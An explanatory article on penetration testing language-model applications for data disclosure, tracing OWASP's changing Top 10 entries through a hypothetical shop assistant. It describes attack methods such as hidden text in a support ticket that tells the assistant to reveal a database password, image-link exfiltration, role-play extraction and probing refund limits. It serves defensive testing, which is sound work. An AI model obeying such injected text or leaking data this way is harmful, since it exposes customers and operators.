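# Penetration testing of language models for information disclosure, and OWASP's guidance on input sanitisation, output filtering and access control

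## What a deployed language model can disclose, and what it means to test it

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Companies build chat assistants, document search and email helpers on such models, and most of these applications need information that outsiders should not have. Information disclosure occurs when confidential data reaches a person or channel not authorised to receive it. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break a system's security. The testers report their findings with evidence that others can reproduce.

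The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, keeps a list of the main risks in applications built on language models. In the newest edition, published in August (OWASP, 2026), sensitive information disclosure ranks second, behind prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* counts personal and financial details, health records, business data, legal documents and security credentials as sensitive.

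### One request, from prompt to log

An online shop might run an assistant on its help page. A customer logs in and asks where the refund is for a kettle she sent back two weeks ago. The shop's application puts other text around her message before sending it to the model.

The system prompt comes first and holds the developer's instructions, which the application normally keeps from the user, such as to be polite, to discuss only the shop's own products and to approve refunds up to £40 without a human. A competitor might want to read these instructions, and a fraudster would want to know the £40 limit. The model also receives descriptions of the tools it may call. SecureFlag, a security vendor, calls the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any retrieved policy text "hidden context".

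The customer's own message can be sensitive too, because people paste in card numbers and whole email threads. If the shop rents its model from another company, that company receives the text and, depending on the service, may store it.

Next the application searches the shop's help pages, policy papers and old support tickets for passages about refunds, and adds the best matches to the input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The help pages are public, but the tickets contain other customers' names and complaints. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives a similar example, in which a member of staff asks a document assistant about the refund process for one customer, and the answer includes that customer's details and some internal notes.

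Those documents don't show where this refund is, so the model writes a request to a tool, in this case a small program that looks up orders. The program returns a record, which may include an address, part of a card number and a fraud score, and the application adds the record to the model's input. If the program takes the account number from the login session, the customer can reach only her own orders. But if it uses whatever number the model wrote, she may be able to steer the model into writing someone else's.

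The model itself can also hold passages of its training text in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. If the shop trained the model further on last year's support chats, the weights may contain information about some of those customers.

The answer then goes to the customer's screen, and sometimes beyond it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that attackers can exploit the way chat windows display images. The model writes an image link with private data in the address, and when the browser tries to load the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server. Any route by which data leaves the system, whether an answer, a web request, a tool call or a log, is an exfiltration channel.

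Finally, the application logs the exchange, often with the retrieved documents and the order record. Engineers and support managers read these logs, and an outside analytics firm may too. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reported that in early 2026 a long-established retailer exposed millions of customer interactions with its AI chat system to the public. The underlying platform can also fail. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) described a flaw in Dialogflow CX, which companies use to build assistants like the shop's. Someone who compromised one chatbot could silently watch its conversations and, in some cases, interfere with other chatbots in the same cloud project.

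### One stream of tokens

The system prompt, the customer's message, the tickets and the order record reach the model as a single sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains how developers try to structure this sequence with role tags, short labels that mark whether each stretch of text comes from the system, the user or a tool. The tags also indicate rank. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat text from a tool as information rather than as instructions. But the tags are themselves tokens, and no separate code stops the model from acting on a sentence inside a support ticket, so whether it does depends on what it learned in training.

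Training does help models resist injected commands. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain commands hidden in a web page succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against all but one model. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. By this measure, models assigned text written in the style of one role to that role, even when the text was inside another role's tags. An attacker can imitate a role's style without controlling the tags, which the developer sets.

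*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for separating instructions from data. Better prompts and further training did not produce a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025) tried changing the architecture. An ordinary model turns a token into the same list of numbers, its embedding, whether the token is in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount, so that instructions and data differ from the network's first layer onward. The network must still learn to use this difference.

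*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes a similar problem in older telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Schneier and NIST both compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form.

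*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison between the two dangerous. Web developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs it. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the same way. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into making a request for them. The shop's assistant fits this description if it can look up every order but the customer may see only her own.

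### Four kinds of leak

The leak that comes from the weights is memorised training text, meaning passages the model has stored closely enough to reproduce. Memorisation still matters in commercial products. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire copyrighted books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since superseded. A permission check on the shop's database cannot prevent this, because the model reproduces memorised text without querying the database.

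A model can leak hidden context from its input. NIST notes that a carefully built prompt can be a commercial secret, and that a user can sometimes extract database rows or PDF text that the model was given only to summarise in general terms, just by asking. The harm depends on what leaks. An instruction to be polite is useless to an attacker, but a refund threshold or a description of a tool that changes delivery addresses is useful.

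Third, one user or tenant (a client organisation on a shared service) may receive another's data. Tom's Guide's *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users* (2025) covered a flaw that let users access other people's private prompts and the replies. Meta fixed it in January 2025, about a month after the security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia reported it. Asana, which makes work management software, had a similar bug in a feature that connects its data to outside language models. BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data* traces the bug to poor isolation between tenants on the connecting server.

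Credentials are passwords, access keys and one-time codes. They can appear in training text, hidden context or another user's records. They deserve their own category because a leaked credential can expose other systems. For example, someone who obtains the shop's database password can access the database directly, without going through the chat window.

Data can leak without an attack. In the Isle of Man example, the refund question is honest and the answer discloses too much by accident. Developers also paste configuration files into an assistant for help and forget that the files contain keys. In an induced disclosure, someone deliberately causes the leak. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes one such case, in which attackers could steal emails and authentication codes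 using specially built links that combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

### Injection is a means, disclosure a result

Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The user can type it, which is direct injection, or it can arrive in content the model reads, such as a web page or document, which is indirect injection. An indirect attacker doesn't need access to the chat, only the ability to alter something the application will later fetch, and the victim is often the person using the assistant. OWASP's *AI security testing* gives an example that would suit the kettle shop. An attacker files a support ticket containing white text on a white background, invisible to staff, that instructs the assistant to fetch the main database password and include it in the reply.

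An extraction attack is an attempt to make a model output text from its weights or context that it should not reveal. The attack may use injection or just a plain question.

Disclosure and prompt injection can each happen without the other, although OWASP's testing guide lists the output of sensitive data as "a form of prompt injection". The refund answer that included too much discloses data without any injection. If a user manipulates a car dealer's chatbot into quoting an absurd price, that is an injection, but no data is disclosed. The difference matters to testers because a team that tried only injections on the shop's assistant would never ask the ordinary question that brings up another customer's ticket.

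### What counts as a test

People use "test" for at least four activities, and a good result in one of them can be silent about what another would find.

| Activity | What happens | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A program sends a stock of known attacks and checks the replies for tell-tale patterns | Which known attacks work on the assistant now |
| Benchmark | Researchers put a fixed set of cases to many models and score them alike | How its model compares with others, but nothing about its own order lookup |
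| Penetration test | Authorised testers attack the shop's own system for an agreed period | Particular leaks, with the steps to reproduce them |
| Red teaming | People or programs pursue an attacker's goal, such as one stranger's home address, by any means within the agreed scope | Whether a determined attacker could get there, and by what route |

NIST names Garak and PyRIT, both open-source, among the tools that help developers find weaknesses. It also lists benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which measures whether data returned by a tool can hijack an AI agent (a system that uses a model to choose and carry out actions). NIST sees a role for targeted red teaming by experts too, and cautions that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, more resources or better luck could exploit.

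A client cannot always tell from a test's name what it covers, and the written scope is a better guide. At the start of its guide, OWASP uses "pentesting" for conventional software security and treats simulated attacks on the model as part of AI red teaming. Its later outline for penetration tests of agents, however, includes prompt injection alongside tool calls and infrastructure.

For the shop, a useful penetration test would cover the parts around the model as well as the chat window. Testers would query the document search directly from two customers' accounts and compare the results. If the search returns a passage that the account holder isn't allowed to see, OWASP counts this as a failure even if the model doesn't use it, because the data has already crossed a boundary. Tests through the chat window need to be repeated because the same words can produce a refusal on one run and a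 leak on the next. OWASP therefore asks testers to report how often an attack worked instead of a single pass or fail.

### Three controls, and the dispute over them

Input sanitisation detects, removes, marks or masks dangerous or sensitive content before the model reads it. For example, the shop's code might strip a card number from a message or flag hidden text in a ticket. Output filtering checks the model's output and, where needed, blocks or redacts it before it reaches a user or another program. Access control is a set of rules, enforced by ordinary code, that limit which data a user's request can reach and which actions it can trigger.

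Few people would tell the shop to choose only one of these defences, but they disagree about which it can rely on against an attacker. David C emphasises deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model writes, and is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 OWASP list similarly advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary.

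Filters can protect information that access rules cannot. A permission check on the order database does not stop the model from disclosing its system prompt, a passage it memorised, or a card number that the customer typed in herself. So the shop probably needs filters where their reliability is hardest to establish. Testers can check an access rule by requesting a stranger's order from the database and seeing whether the request is denied. But if a filter stops five hundred attacks, that result covers only those attacks, and a differently worded one may still get through.

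## What OWASP publishes on disclosure, and how its advice has changed

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes free lists of risks for testers to check, so the kettle shop does not have to draw up its own. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests of AI agents, companies with no other connection to OWASP cite these lists in procurement questionnaires and audit findings.

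### What force the documents have

OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body, so ignoring its advice does not in itself break the law. Respan adds that auditors and large buyers still treat the material as a baseline. If a client writes an OWASP standard into a contract, the supplier is contractually bound to meet it.

The documents have different purposes. A Top 10 is an awareness list of the risks its contributors consider most serious, with suggested remedies. A testing guide gives procedures for checking whether a system has those weaknesses. A verification standard lists requirements that an application either meets or fails. OWASP's standard for ordinary software, the Application Security Verification Standard, has roughly 350 requirements in 17 chapters. Because a Top 10 has no such pass-or-fail requirements, a supplier who advertises "compliance" with one has promised rather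 little.

The list for language models comes from OWASP's GenAI Security Project, a community of practitioners, researchers and vendors. The foundation gives the project operational resources, which OWASP describes as limited, so the project also takes sponsorship. In its release on the new edition, OWASP (2026) welcomed four more sponsors, including the security firms F5 and WitnessAI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. Such firms have direct experience of the attacks, but they also gain when buyers worry about those attacks, which is one reason to examine how OWASP sets its rankings.

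### Sixth, then second

OWASP ranked sensitive information disclosure sixth in its first list of risks for language models, published in August 2023. It moved the risk up to second in the 2025 edition, published in November 2024, and kept it there in August 2026.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, Wilson explained the rise by saying that developers often assume a model will protect private data by itself, but that his project had repeatedly seen model outputs or compromised systems expose it. The rank came from a vote among practitioners, not from a count of incidents.

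The 2023 entry, OWASP's *LLM06*, dealt mainly with training data and the model's answers. It left threat modelling, infrastructure security and sandboxing (running software where it can do little damage) out of scope. It included one concrete rule about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a company's own data. Developers should not fine-tune a model on information that only the most privileged users may see if less privileged users will also use it. For instance, the shop's managers may read internal fraud notes, but those notes should stay out of the training data for an assistant that serves customers.

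The OWASP entry for 2025 gives access control its own heading and adds several technical measures, such as adding noise to data to prevent anyone from reconstructing individual records. It replaces the rule about fine-tuning with a general principle of least privilege, under which each user or process gets only the data it needs. Readers in the shop's position lose useful advice, because the shop's developers could secure the order database perfectly and still fine-tune the assistant on the managers' notes.

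According to both entries, a developer's instruction in the system prompt not to return certain kinds of data may help, but the model may not obey it and an attacker may get round it.

The 2026 entry covers a much wider range of places where a leak can occur. According to Respan, these include the arguments a model writes into a tool call, its reasoning traces (the working it writes before an answer), retrieved passages, logs and embeddings. OWASP wants developers to apply the same classification and redaction rules to all of these as to the final answer. The entry also covers signals that contain no text, such as how long a reply takes. If a service stores and reuses earlier work, an unusually quick reply can reveal that somebody recently sent the same text.

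OWASP has also changed how it judges severity. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the penetration-testing company Citadelo, severity now depends on what a recipient can learn, whether or not the disclosed text reads like ordinary language. A customer's address written backwards or spread over three replies still reveals the address, but a tester who searches the shop's answers only for complete addresses would miss it.

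### From leaked prompts to hidden context

OWASP's first list had no separate entry for leaked instructions. It added System Prompt Leakage at number seven in the 2025 edition, after many in the community asked for it. Recent incidents had shown that developers could not safely assume system prompts stay secret.

In 2026 OWASP renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure and ranked it eighth. The entry now covers all of the hidden context, including workflow criteria, rather than only the system prompt. According to Respan's paraphrase, the definition includes inferring or reconstructing this material as well as extracting it. At the kettle shop, a fraudster could request refunds of £38, £40 and £42 and see which go through without human involvement. He would then know the £40 limit even though the assistant never repeated any of its instructions.

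Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's article that quotes the edition at length, describes the entry's severity scale, which runs from informational, for a leak that helps nobody, to critical, for one that lets an attacker run code or steal data in bulk. Most of the harm comes from what the attacker does next. For example, someone who has read the refund tool's description can write a much better injection.

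OWASP advises designing "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable", as quoted by Invicti. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, explains that developers should therefore keep passwords and access tokens out of the hidden context and should not rely on it alone to enforce permissions. In its 2025 disclosure entry, OWASP had also advised developers to limit users' access to a system's initial settings. The shop can still do that, as long as nothing depends on that limit working.

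With each edition OWASP has renumbered the risks, so an identifier without a year is ambiguous.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Hidden context exposure | No entry | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 |
| Improper output handling | LLM02, as Insecure Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM10 |
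| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | No entry | LLM08 | LLM09 |
| Unbounded consumption | LLM04, as Model Denial of Service | LLM10 | LLM06 |

OWASP's identifier "LLM06" referred to data leaks in 2023, assistants with too much power in 2025 and runaway costs in 2026. "LLM02" referred to unsafe handling of the model's output before it referred to disclosure. Respan advises testers to record the edition beside every identifier.

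The table also shows that OWASP spreads the leaks a disclosure test looks for across several entries. If the document search returns one client's files to another, the weakness may belong under vectors and embeddings. The image link that sends private data to an attacker's server now comes under improper output handling, because the 2026 entry covers programs that automatically fetch any address the model writes. An access key in the system prompt falls under both hidden context and sensitive information. A client who orders a test only "against LLM02" could therefore get one that misses some of these leaks.

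### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked the vote against recorded incidents. It collected 7,714 of them from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that his team built classifiers to sort the records into categories. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted.

The incidents count for a quarter of the ranking and the vote for three quarters. The project's leaders said they did not want one noisy year of data to overrule the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move a risk by a tier where the vote and the incident data differed widely.

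If OWASP had simply averaged each risk's positions, weighting the vote at 0.75 and the incident record at 0.25, a risk that came ninth in the vote and second in the record would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25. That roughly matches the result for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the record, and finished seventh. The method fails for prompt injection, which came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Prompt injection would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, while disclosure, if it came second on both counts, would score 2 and take first place.

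So OWASP probably did not just combine rank positions. It may have used vote totals, where a big lead counts for more than a narrow one, or its leaders may have applied some judgement at the end. Invicti's explanation suggests judgement, because it attributes prompt injection keeping the top spot mainly to how OWASP interpreted the low incident count.

Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than the job needs, rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti calls excessive agency's climb the biggest on the list. The rise of excessive agency matters more for the shop, because an assistant with access to every order can disclose any of them.

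### Why so few recorded injections?

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the edition: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the count understates the danger because companies are already spending money to prevent attacks.

This has some support, since most of the models Ye and colleagues tested resisted plain injected commands. But a low count could have several other causes, some of them unrelated to defence.

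The classifiers may have filed injections under other categories. In the support ticket with invisible text, the cause is an injection, the result is the disclosure of a password, and excessive agency made the attack possible. If classifiers must choose one category and choose it by the harm, they will not count this case as an injection. This is more likely if excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to misbehave, as Respan's summary says. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public collection of 7,725 cases, stores the OWASP categories for each incident as a list, so one case can count under several. OWASP may have followed a different rule, and the rule it used affects how causes rank against results.

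The choice of databases matters too, because public vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in named products that many people run. The shop's assistant is a one-off, and if a customer tricks it, the shop can rewrite a prompt the same afternoon without reporting the problem. Conventional bugs routinely get entries. One entry describes a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that lets an attacker crash a program by supplying a number in the wrong format. If OWASP's corpus contains many bugs of this kind, they push other categories up and injection down.

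Some victims never find out. An employee whose assistant reads a poisoned web page may see a normal answer while the browser sends her data elsewhere. Identifying an injection also usually requires the attacker's text, which a short incident report may leave out. OWASP set aside 1,075 records, about 14% of the total, because they lacked detail, and injections may be over-represented among them.

It is also possible that attackers seldom use injection. The retailer that exposed millions of its chat records let strangers get customer data without it. If criminals usually have an easier route, the count is low because the attack is uncommon, and practitioners may be ranking it too high.

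Two remarks from people who accept OWASP's ranking fit poorly with the idea that defences alone keep the number of recorded injection incidents down. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti calls injection through images, audio and video "mostly undefended", and defences can't explain low numbers where there are none. Disclosure is also hard to reconcile with this idea, because companies work hard to prevent data leaks, yet leaks appear in the record about as often as the voters expected.

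A proper test of whether defence explains the count would compare companies whose assistants face the same number of attempts. If it does, poorly defended assistants should suffer many more successful injections than well-defended ones. Public incident databases mostly record successes, so they can't supply the number of attempts. They can't easily show a trend either. A single total for one corpus doesn't show whether injections are becoming more or less common, so it can't confirm Citadelo's claim that exploitation in production is becoming "increasingly rare".

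OWASP's explanation is plausible, and the incident data neither confirm nor refute it. Prompt injection stands first because practitioners voted for it.

The same doubts apply to the entry for disclosure, where OWASP says its confidence is highest because the vote and the record agree. Disclosure is a result, so its count can include leaks with any cause, even ordinary programming errors such as the ones at Meta and Asana. The agreement is good evidence that these applications leak data, but it doesn't show whether the shop should spend its money on output filters or on separating customers' records properly.

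### From resisting the attack to limiting the damage

The 2026 edition, as quoted by Invicti, advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Wilson admits that this is a change of mind. He told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, something careful developers could largely avoid, but that this turned out to be false.

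OWASP still advises cleaning the input, but Citadelo interprets its guidance as now giving this lower priority than limits on what the model may do and where its output may go. According to Respan, OWASP's entry on output handling advises developers to trust the model no more than they would trust an unknown user, and to check what it writes before passing it to other parts of the system. For the same reason, testers should send requests straight to the shop's order lookup, as if somebody had already fooled the assistant.

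Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts the principle but expects the industry to misread it. He told ReversingLabs that security staff who hear "contain the damage" will add one more approval step. He thinks nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew on every run, and that developers would do better to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. That is reasonable for many kinds of failure but works badly for disclosure, because once a stranger has read someone's address, detecting the leak quickly cannot undo it.

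Containment also cannot protect another customer's complaint once it is in the model's input, so only a check on the output can stop it from leaking.

The project's leaders say they can support their advice with evidence for the first time. The incidents show where harm occurs, but they are weaker evidence that limiting what a fooled model can do reduces that harm, because they provide no comparison between systems with and without such limits.

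OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers a model that serves as one component of an application. OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December of that year, for models that use tools, carry memory between sessions and set off further actions. The shop's assistant is a borderline case, since it answers questions but also looks up orders and approves refunds. OWASP recommends reading both lists in such cases. It has since also taken over the Agent Control Standard, a donated document about enforcing limits while an agent is running.

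### The guides behind the list

A Top 10 lists what might go wrong, but the shop's testers need other documents to find out whether it does. OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Guide, published in January 2025, divides an assessment into four phases: model evaluation, implementation, system and runtime. The shop's testers would first test the model on its own, including whether it repeats memorised text. They would then test the prompts, filters and document search that the developers built around it, then the whole deployed system with its servers and connections, and finally what happens when real customers and staff use it.

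The first version of the AI Testing Guide followed in November 2025. It is closer to a handbook of individual tests, and OWASP's repository lists 32 of them in four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. The guide also covers fairness, reliability and legal compliance, because its contributors think a secure system can still be untrustworthy. A team hired only to look for leaks would use part of it. Respan says the guides relate to the Top 10 as OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide relates to its older list for websites.

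OWASP calls the AI Exchange a "living publication" and does not issue it in editions. More than 70 selected authors maintain it, and anyone in the community may help to improve it. The text can change from one week to the next, so a tester who relies on it should record the date they read it.

OWASP also runs a project for an AI Security Verification Standard, which applies the approach of its standard for ordinary software to AI systems. A company that wants to hold a supplier to a security standard needs one like this, with requirements that a tester can mark as met or unmet. The contract should name the version of the standard.

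## How a disclosure test is run

Suppose the kettle shop hires a team to find out whether its assistant leaks information. OWASP divides such work into eight steps: set the scope, study the system, identify threats, design attacks, run them, assess the risks, choose remedies and retest. For a disclosure test, the team must also plant false secrets, so that it can recognise a leak, and trace every leak to the part of the system that caused it.

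### Permission and scope

The shop first gives the testers written permission, because they will spend days trying to read records that don't belong to them, and unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The permission lists the systems, accounts and dates, and a contact at the shop whom the testers can ring if they break something. It covers only what the shop controls. If the shop rents its model from one company and its document search from another, the testers must check whether those companies' terms allow the test.

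The agreement also needs a rule for accidents, because an attack aimed at an invented customer may expose a real customer's data. A sensible rule is that the testers stop, keep only the data they need to prove the leak, and tell the shop the same day, since it may have a legal duty to report the breach.

Testers can run most attacks against a copy of the assistant that uses invented customer records. OWASP advises giving the copy the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and sending attacks through the application's own interface rather than straight to the model, so that the filters are tested too. If the copy has wider access to the order database than the live assistant, the testers will report leaks that customers could never cause. A few attempts on the live service with dummy accounts are a useful check.

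### Who might want what

The testers next list the data the assistant can reach, who may see each item, the tools the model can call and the exfiltration channels. They can't take this list from a public benchmark. According to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), leakage depends on the particular records, documents and prompts an application can reach, which generic benchmarks don't cover.

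Whether an item is secret also depends on who is asking and why. In IMDA's example, a bank's chatbot may give a customer's account number to a service representative but should not add the customer's home address, which has nothing to do with the task.

The testers need to decide whom they are pretending to be. An anonymous visitor to the help page should get only public information. A paying customer has a login and an order number to experiment with, and anyone can become one by making a small purchase. An employee starts with much more access, and the testers check whether the assistant gives them anything beyond it, such as the managers' fraud notes. The testers can also play someone who writes text that the assistant later reads, such as a support ticket.

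For this last attacker, OWASP tells testers to plant text only through access the attacker would realistically have, such as a ticket comment or a shared-drive upload. A tester who writes directly into the search database skips what may be the hardest part of the attack.

In a black-box test, the testers see only what the chosen attacker sees, while in an informed test they also get the prompts, code and logs. A black-box test gives a better idea of what an outsider could do, but the testers spend time guessing things the application's owner could have told them. IMDA's testers start with a black-box test, then examine the application's components when the results fall short. In a disclosure test, someone on the team needs the logs from the start, because the chat window often doesn't show whether the model leaked information or made it up. The people who write the attacks could still work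 without inside information while a colleague reads the logs.

### Three canaries

A canary is a unique, harmless marker that testers plant as a stand-in for a secret. A random string of twelve letters and digits has 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possible values, so a model that outputs the right one was almost certainly exposed to it. But such a string looks like a password, so a filter that catches passwords might block it and still let an ordinary address through. The test would then overstate how well the filter works. Where possible, a canary should therefore have the same form as the secret it replaces.

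The testers plant three sets of made-up details in the shop's copy. First, they add a random reference code to the system prompt and change the refund limit from £40 to £37.60, an amount the model is unlikely to guess. Second, they create a customer who lives at 14 Quillfeather Row, a street that doesn't exist. Third, they write a staff-only memo about the recall of an imaginary kettle. They upload the memo the way staff normally would, so that the test covers the real indexing process.

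The limit and the recall have an advantage over the code because the testers can recognise them even when the model paraphrases. The testers mustn't mention any of these details in their questions, because the model may then repeat what they typed. IMDA also advises using canaries sparingly, since they can change how an application behaves.

| Canary | Pass condition | Log that proves it |
|---|---|---|
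| Reference code and £37.60 limit in the system prompt | Neither leaves by any route, whether whole, in pieces, encoded or paraphrased | The complete input to the model, next to its answers, tool calls and web requests |
| Address in another customer's record | The order lookup refuses every request for the record from a different customer's session | The lookup's log of who was logged in, which account the request named and what the lookup returned |
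| Recall memo for staff | The search never returns the memo to a customer, though it does return it to staff | The search log, with the user's identity, the query and the passages returned |

For the address and the memo, the condition applies to the model's input, because data that reaches the model has already crossed a boundary. The system prompt has to be in the input, so testers can only check whether its contents appear in the output. Leaking the refund limit is more serious than leaking the reference code alone, which is minor.

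Testers must be able to confirm from the log that the canary was in the model's input. If a conversation grew so long that the application dropped the start of the input, including the system prompt containing the canary, the absence of a leak is not evidence that the application prevents disclosure.

For monitoring, OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the date, time and user along with inputs, outputs and the system's behaviour, so that staff can reconstruct an incident. An organisation that keeps only the outputs could not show that it met the second and third conditions. Fuller logs are also more valuable to a thief, so the testers should check who can open them.

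### Ordinary questions first

Before any attack, the testers confirm that the controls work in normal use. OWASP's reason is that without this baseline, nobody can tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. For example, when the invented customer logs in and asks where her parcel is going, the assistant should tell her. When a member of staff asks about recalls, it should mention the invented kettle.

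Then a different customer asks ordinary questions, such as how refunds work or whether any kettles are unsafe. If a canary appears at this stage, the shop has an accidental leak. This may be more urgent than any leak the later attacks expose, because honest customers can trigger it every day.

An assistant that refuses every request would meet all the conditions on output, so IMDA recommends also testing a small set of legitimate requests and counting how many the application wrongly refuses. The set should include requests for sensitive details that the assistant has to give out to do its job, such as a parcel's address.

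### Sending the attacks

OWASP has a nine-step procedure for testing for prompt injection. Testers collect known attacks and set aside any that would pose an acceptable risk if they succeeded. They adapt the rest to the application and choose a way to detect whether each one succeeds. If the application reads material that outsiders can alter, they put attacks there too. They then vary the wording or encoding, run every attack several times, assess the harm, and decide whether the system has failed. They repeat the procedure as attacks change.

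IMDA advises that most questions should be targeted, asking for something the application holds, such as a named customer's phone number. A few should be general, such as a request for any credit card number, to see whether the assistant invents one. The form of a question also matters. A tester might ask for a customer's email in a sentence, or type the customer's name followed by "Email:" for the model to complete. The tester might also first show the model examples in which an assistant gives away private data.

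Long conversations need their own tests. OWASP warns that a model's resistance to a single message doesn't predict its resistance over a session, and that limits that hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth. IMDA suggests counting the turns before a leak as a rough measure of the effort an attacker needs.

The language of an attack can also affect the result. One of IMDA's case studies covers a manufacturer's internal chatbot that answered questions about proprietary products. Vulcan, a security testing platform, tried to extract product specifications and hidden instructions in English and Chinese, and found that protections that worked in English could fail in Chinese. Role-play, in which the attacker gives the model a character to act, worked best. The case study gives no rates, so the size of the gap between languages is unknown, but a shop whose customers use two languages should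 test in both.

Disclosure is the direct concern of five tests in OWASP's AI Testing Guide, which OWASP still classes as an incubator project. The table shows one way to apply these tests to the shop, and the wording of its procedures is not OWASP's.

| Test | What the shop's testers could do | Result they want |
|---|---|---|
| APP-03, sensitive data leak | Log in as one customer and try to obtain the invented customer's address and the staff memo | Neither reaches the customer |
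| APP-04, input leakage | Type a made-up card number in one customer's session and try to retrieve it from another's | The second customer can't retrieve it |
| APP-07, prompt disclosure | Try to obtain the reference code and the refund limit | Neither leaves the system |
| DAT-01, training data exposure | Give the model the opening of a support chat used in training and compare its continuation with the original | The match is no closer than for a similar chat the model never saw |
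| DAT-02, runtime exfiltration | File a ticket that tells the model to put the address in a link or tool call, then watch outgoing traffic | No outgoing request contains the address |

The testing tool Giskard has a ready-made test similar to APP-04. Its documentation, *Data Privacy & Exfiltration (OWASP LLM 05)*, describes a probe that sends a password, key or token in one conversation and tries to retrieve it in a new one. At the shop, the two conversations should belong to different customers, since an assistant may be meant to remember a customer's earlier conversations.

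Training data is harder to test with canaries because the testers have to plant them before training, which is no longer possible if the shop has already trained its model on last year's chats. IMDA describes the alternative in the table. The tester supplies the exact start of a stored text and checks whether the model completes it. The comparison with an unseen chat matters because support chats are full of stock phrases, and a model can predict "Is there anything else I can help you with?" without having memorised anything.

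In some tests, the testers skip the model and send requests directly to the order lookup, or query the document search with different users' credentials. OWASP adds an attack on the search system's stored embeddings. The testers act as someone who has stolen a backup and try to reconstruct the original text from these lists of numbers. If they succeed, the shop needs to guard the embeddings as carefully as the tickets.

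### What the tools do

Broadly, Garak, PyRIT and promptfoo all generate test prompts, send them and judge the replies. The stock attacks that come with such tools save testers from writing many prompts by hand. Many tools can also swap words for synonyms or encode a request to get it past a filter.

In its review of such tools, OWASP lists garak as developed by NVIDIA, PyRIT by Microsoft and promptfoo by a community of contributors. Promptfoo's main code was open source, but its red-teaming code had a proprietary licence. The review describes the tools as of September 2024, so testers should check the current owner, licence and version before relying on them.

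More important for the shop, OWASP's review lists all three tools as testing for some form of prompt injection, but none as testing for data disclosure or leaks of the model's input. Even if newer versions do more, their stock attacks won't include anything specific to Quillfeather Row, so the testers have to write questions about the shop's own data and specify which strings the tool should look for.

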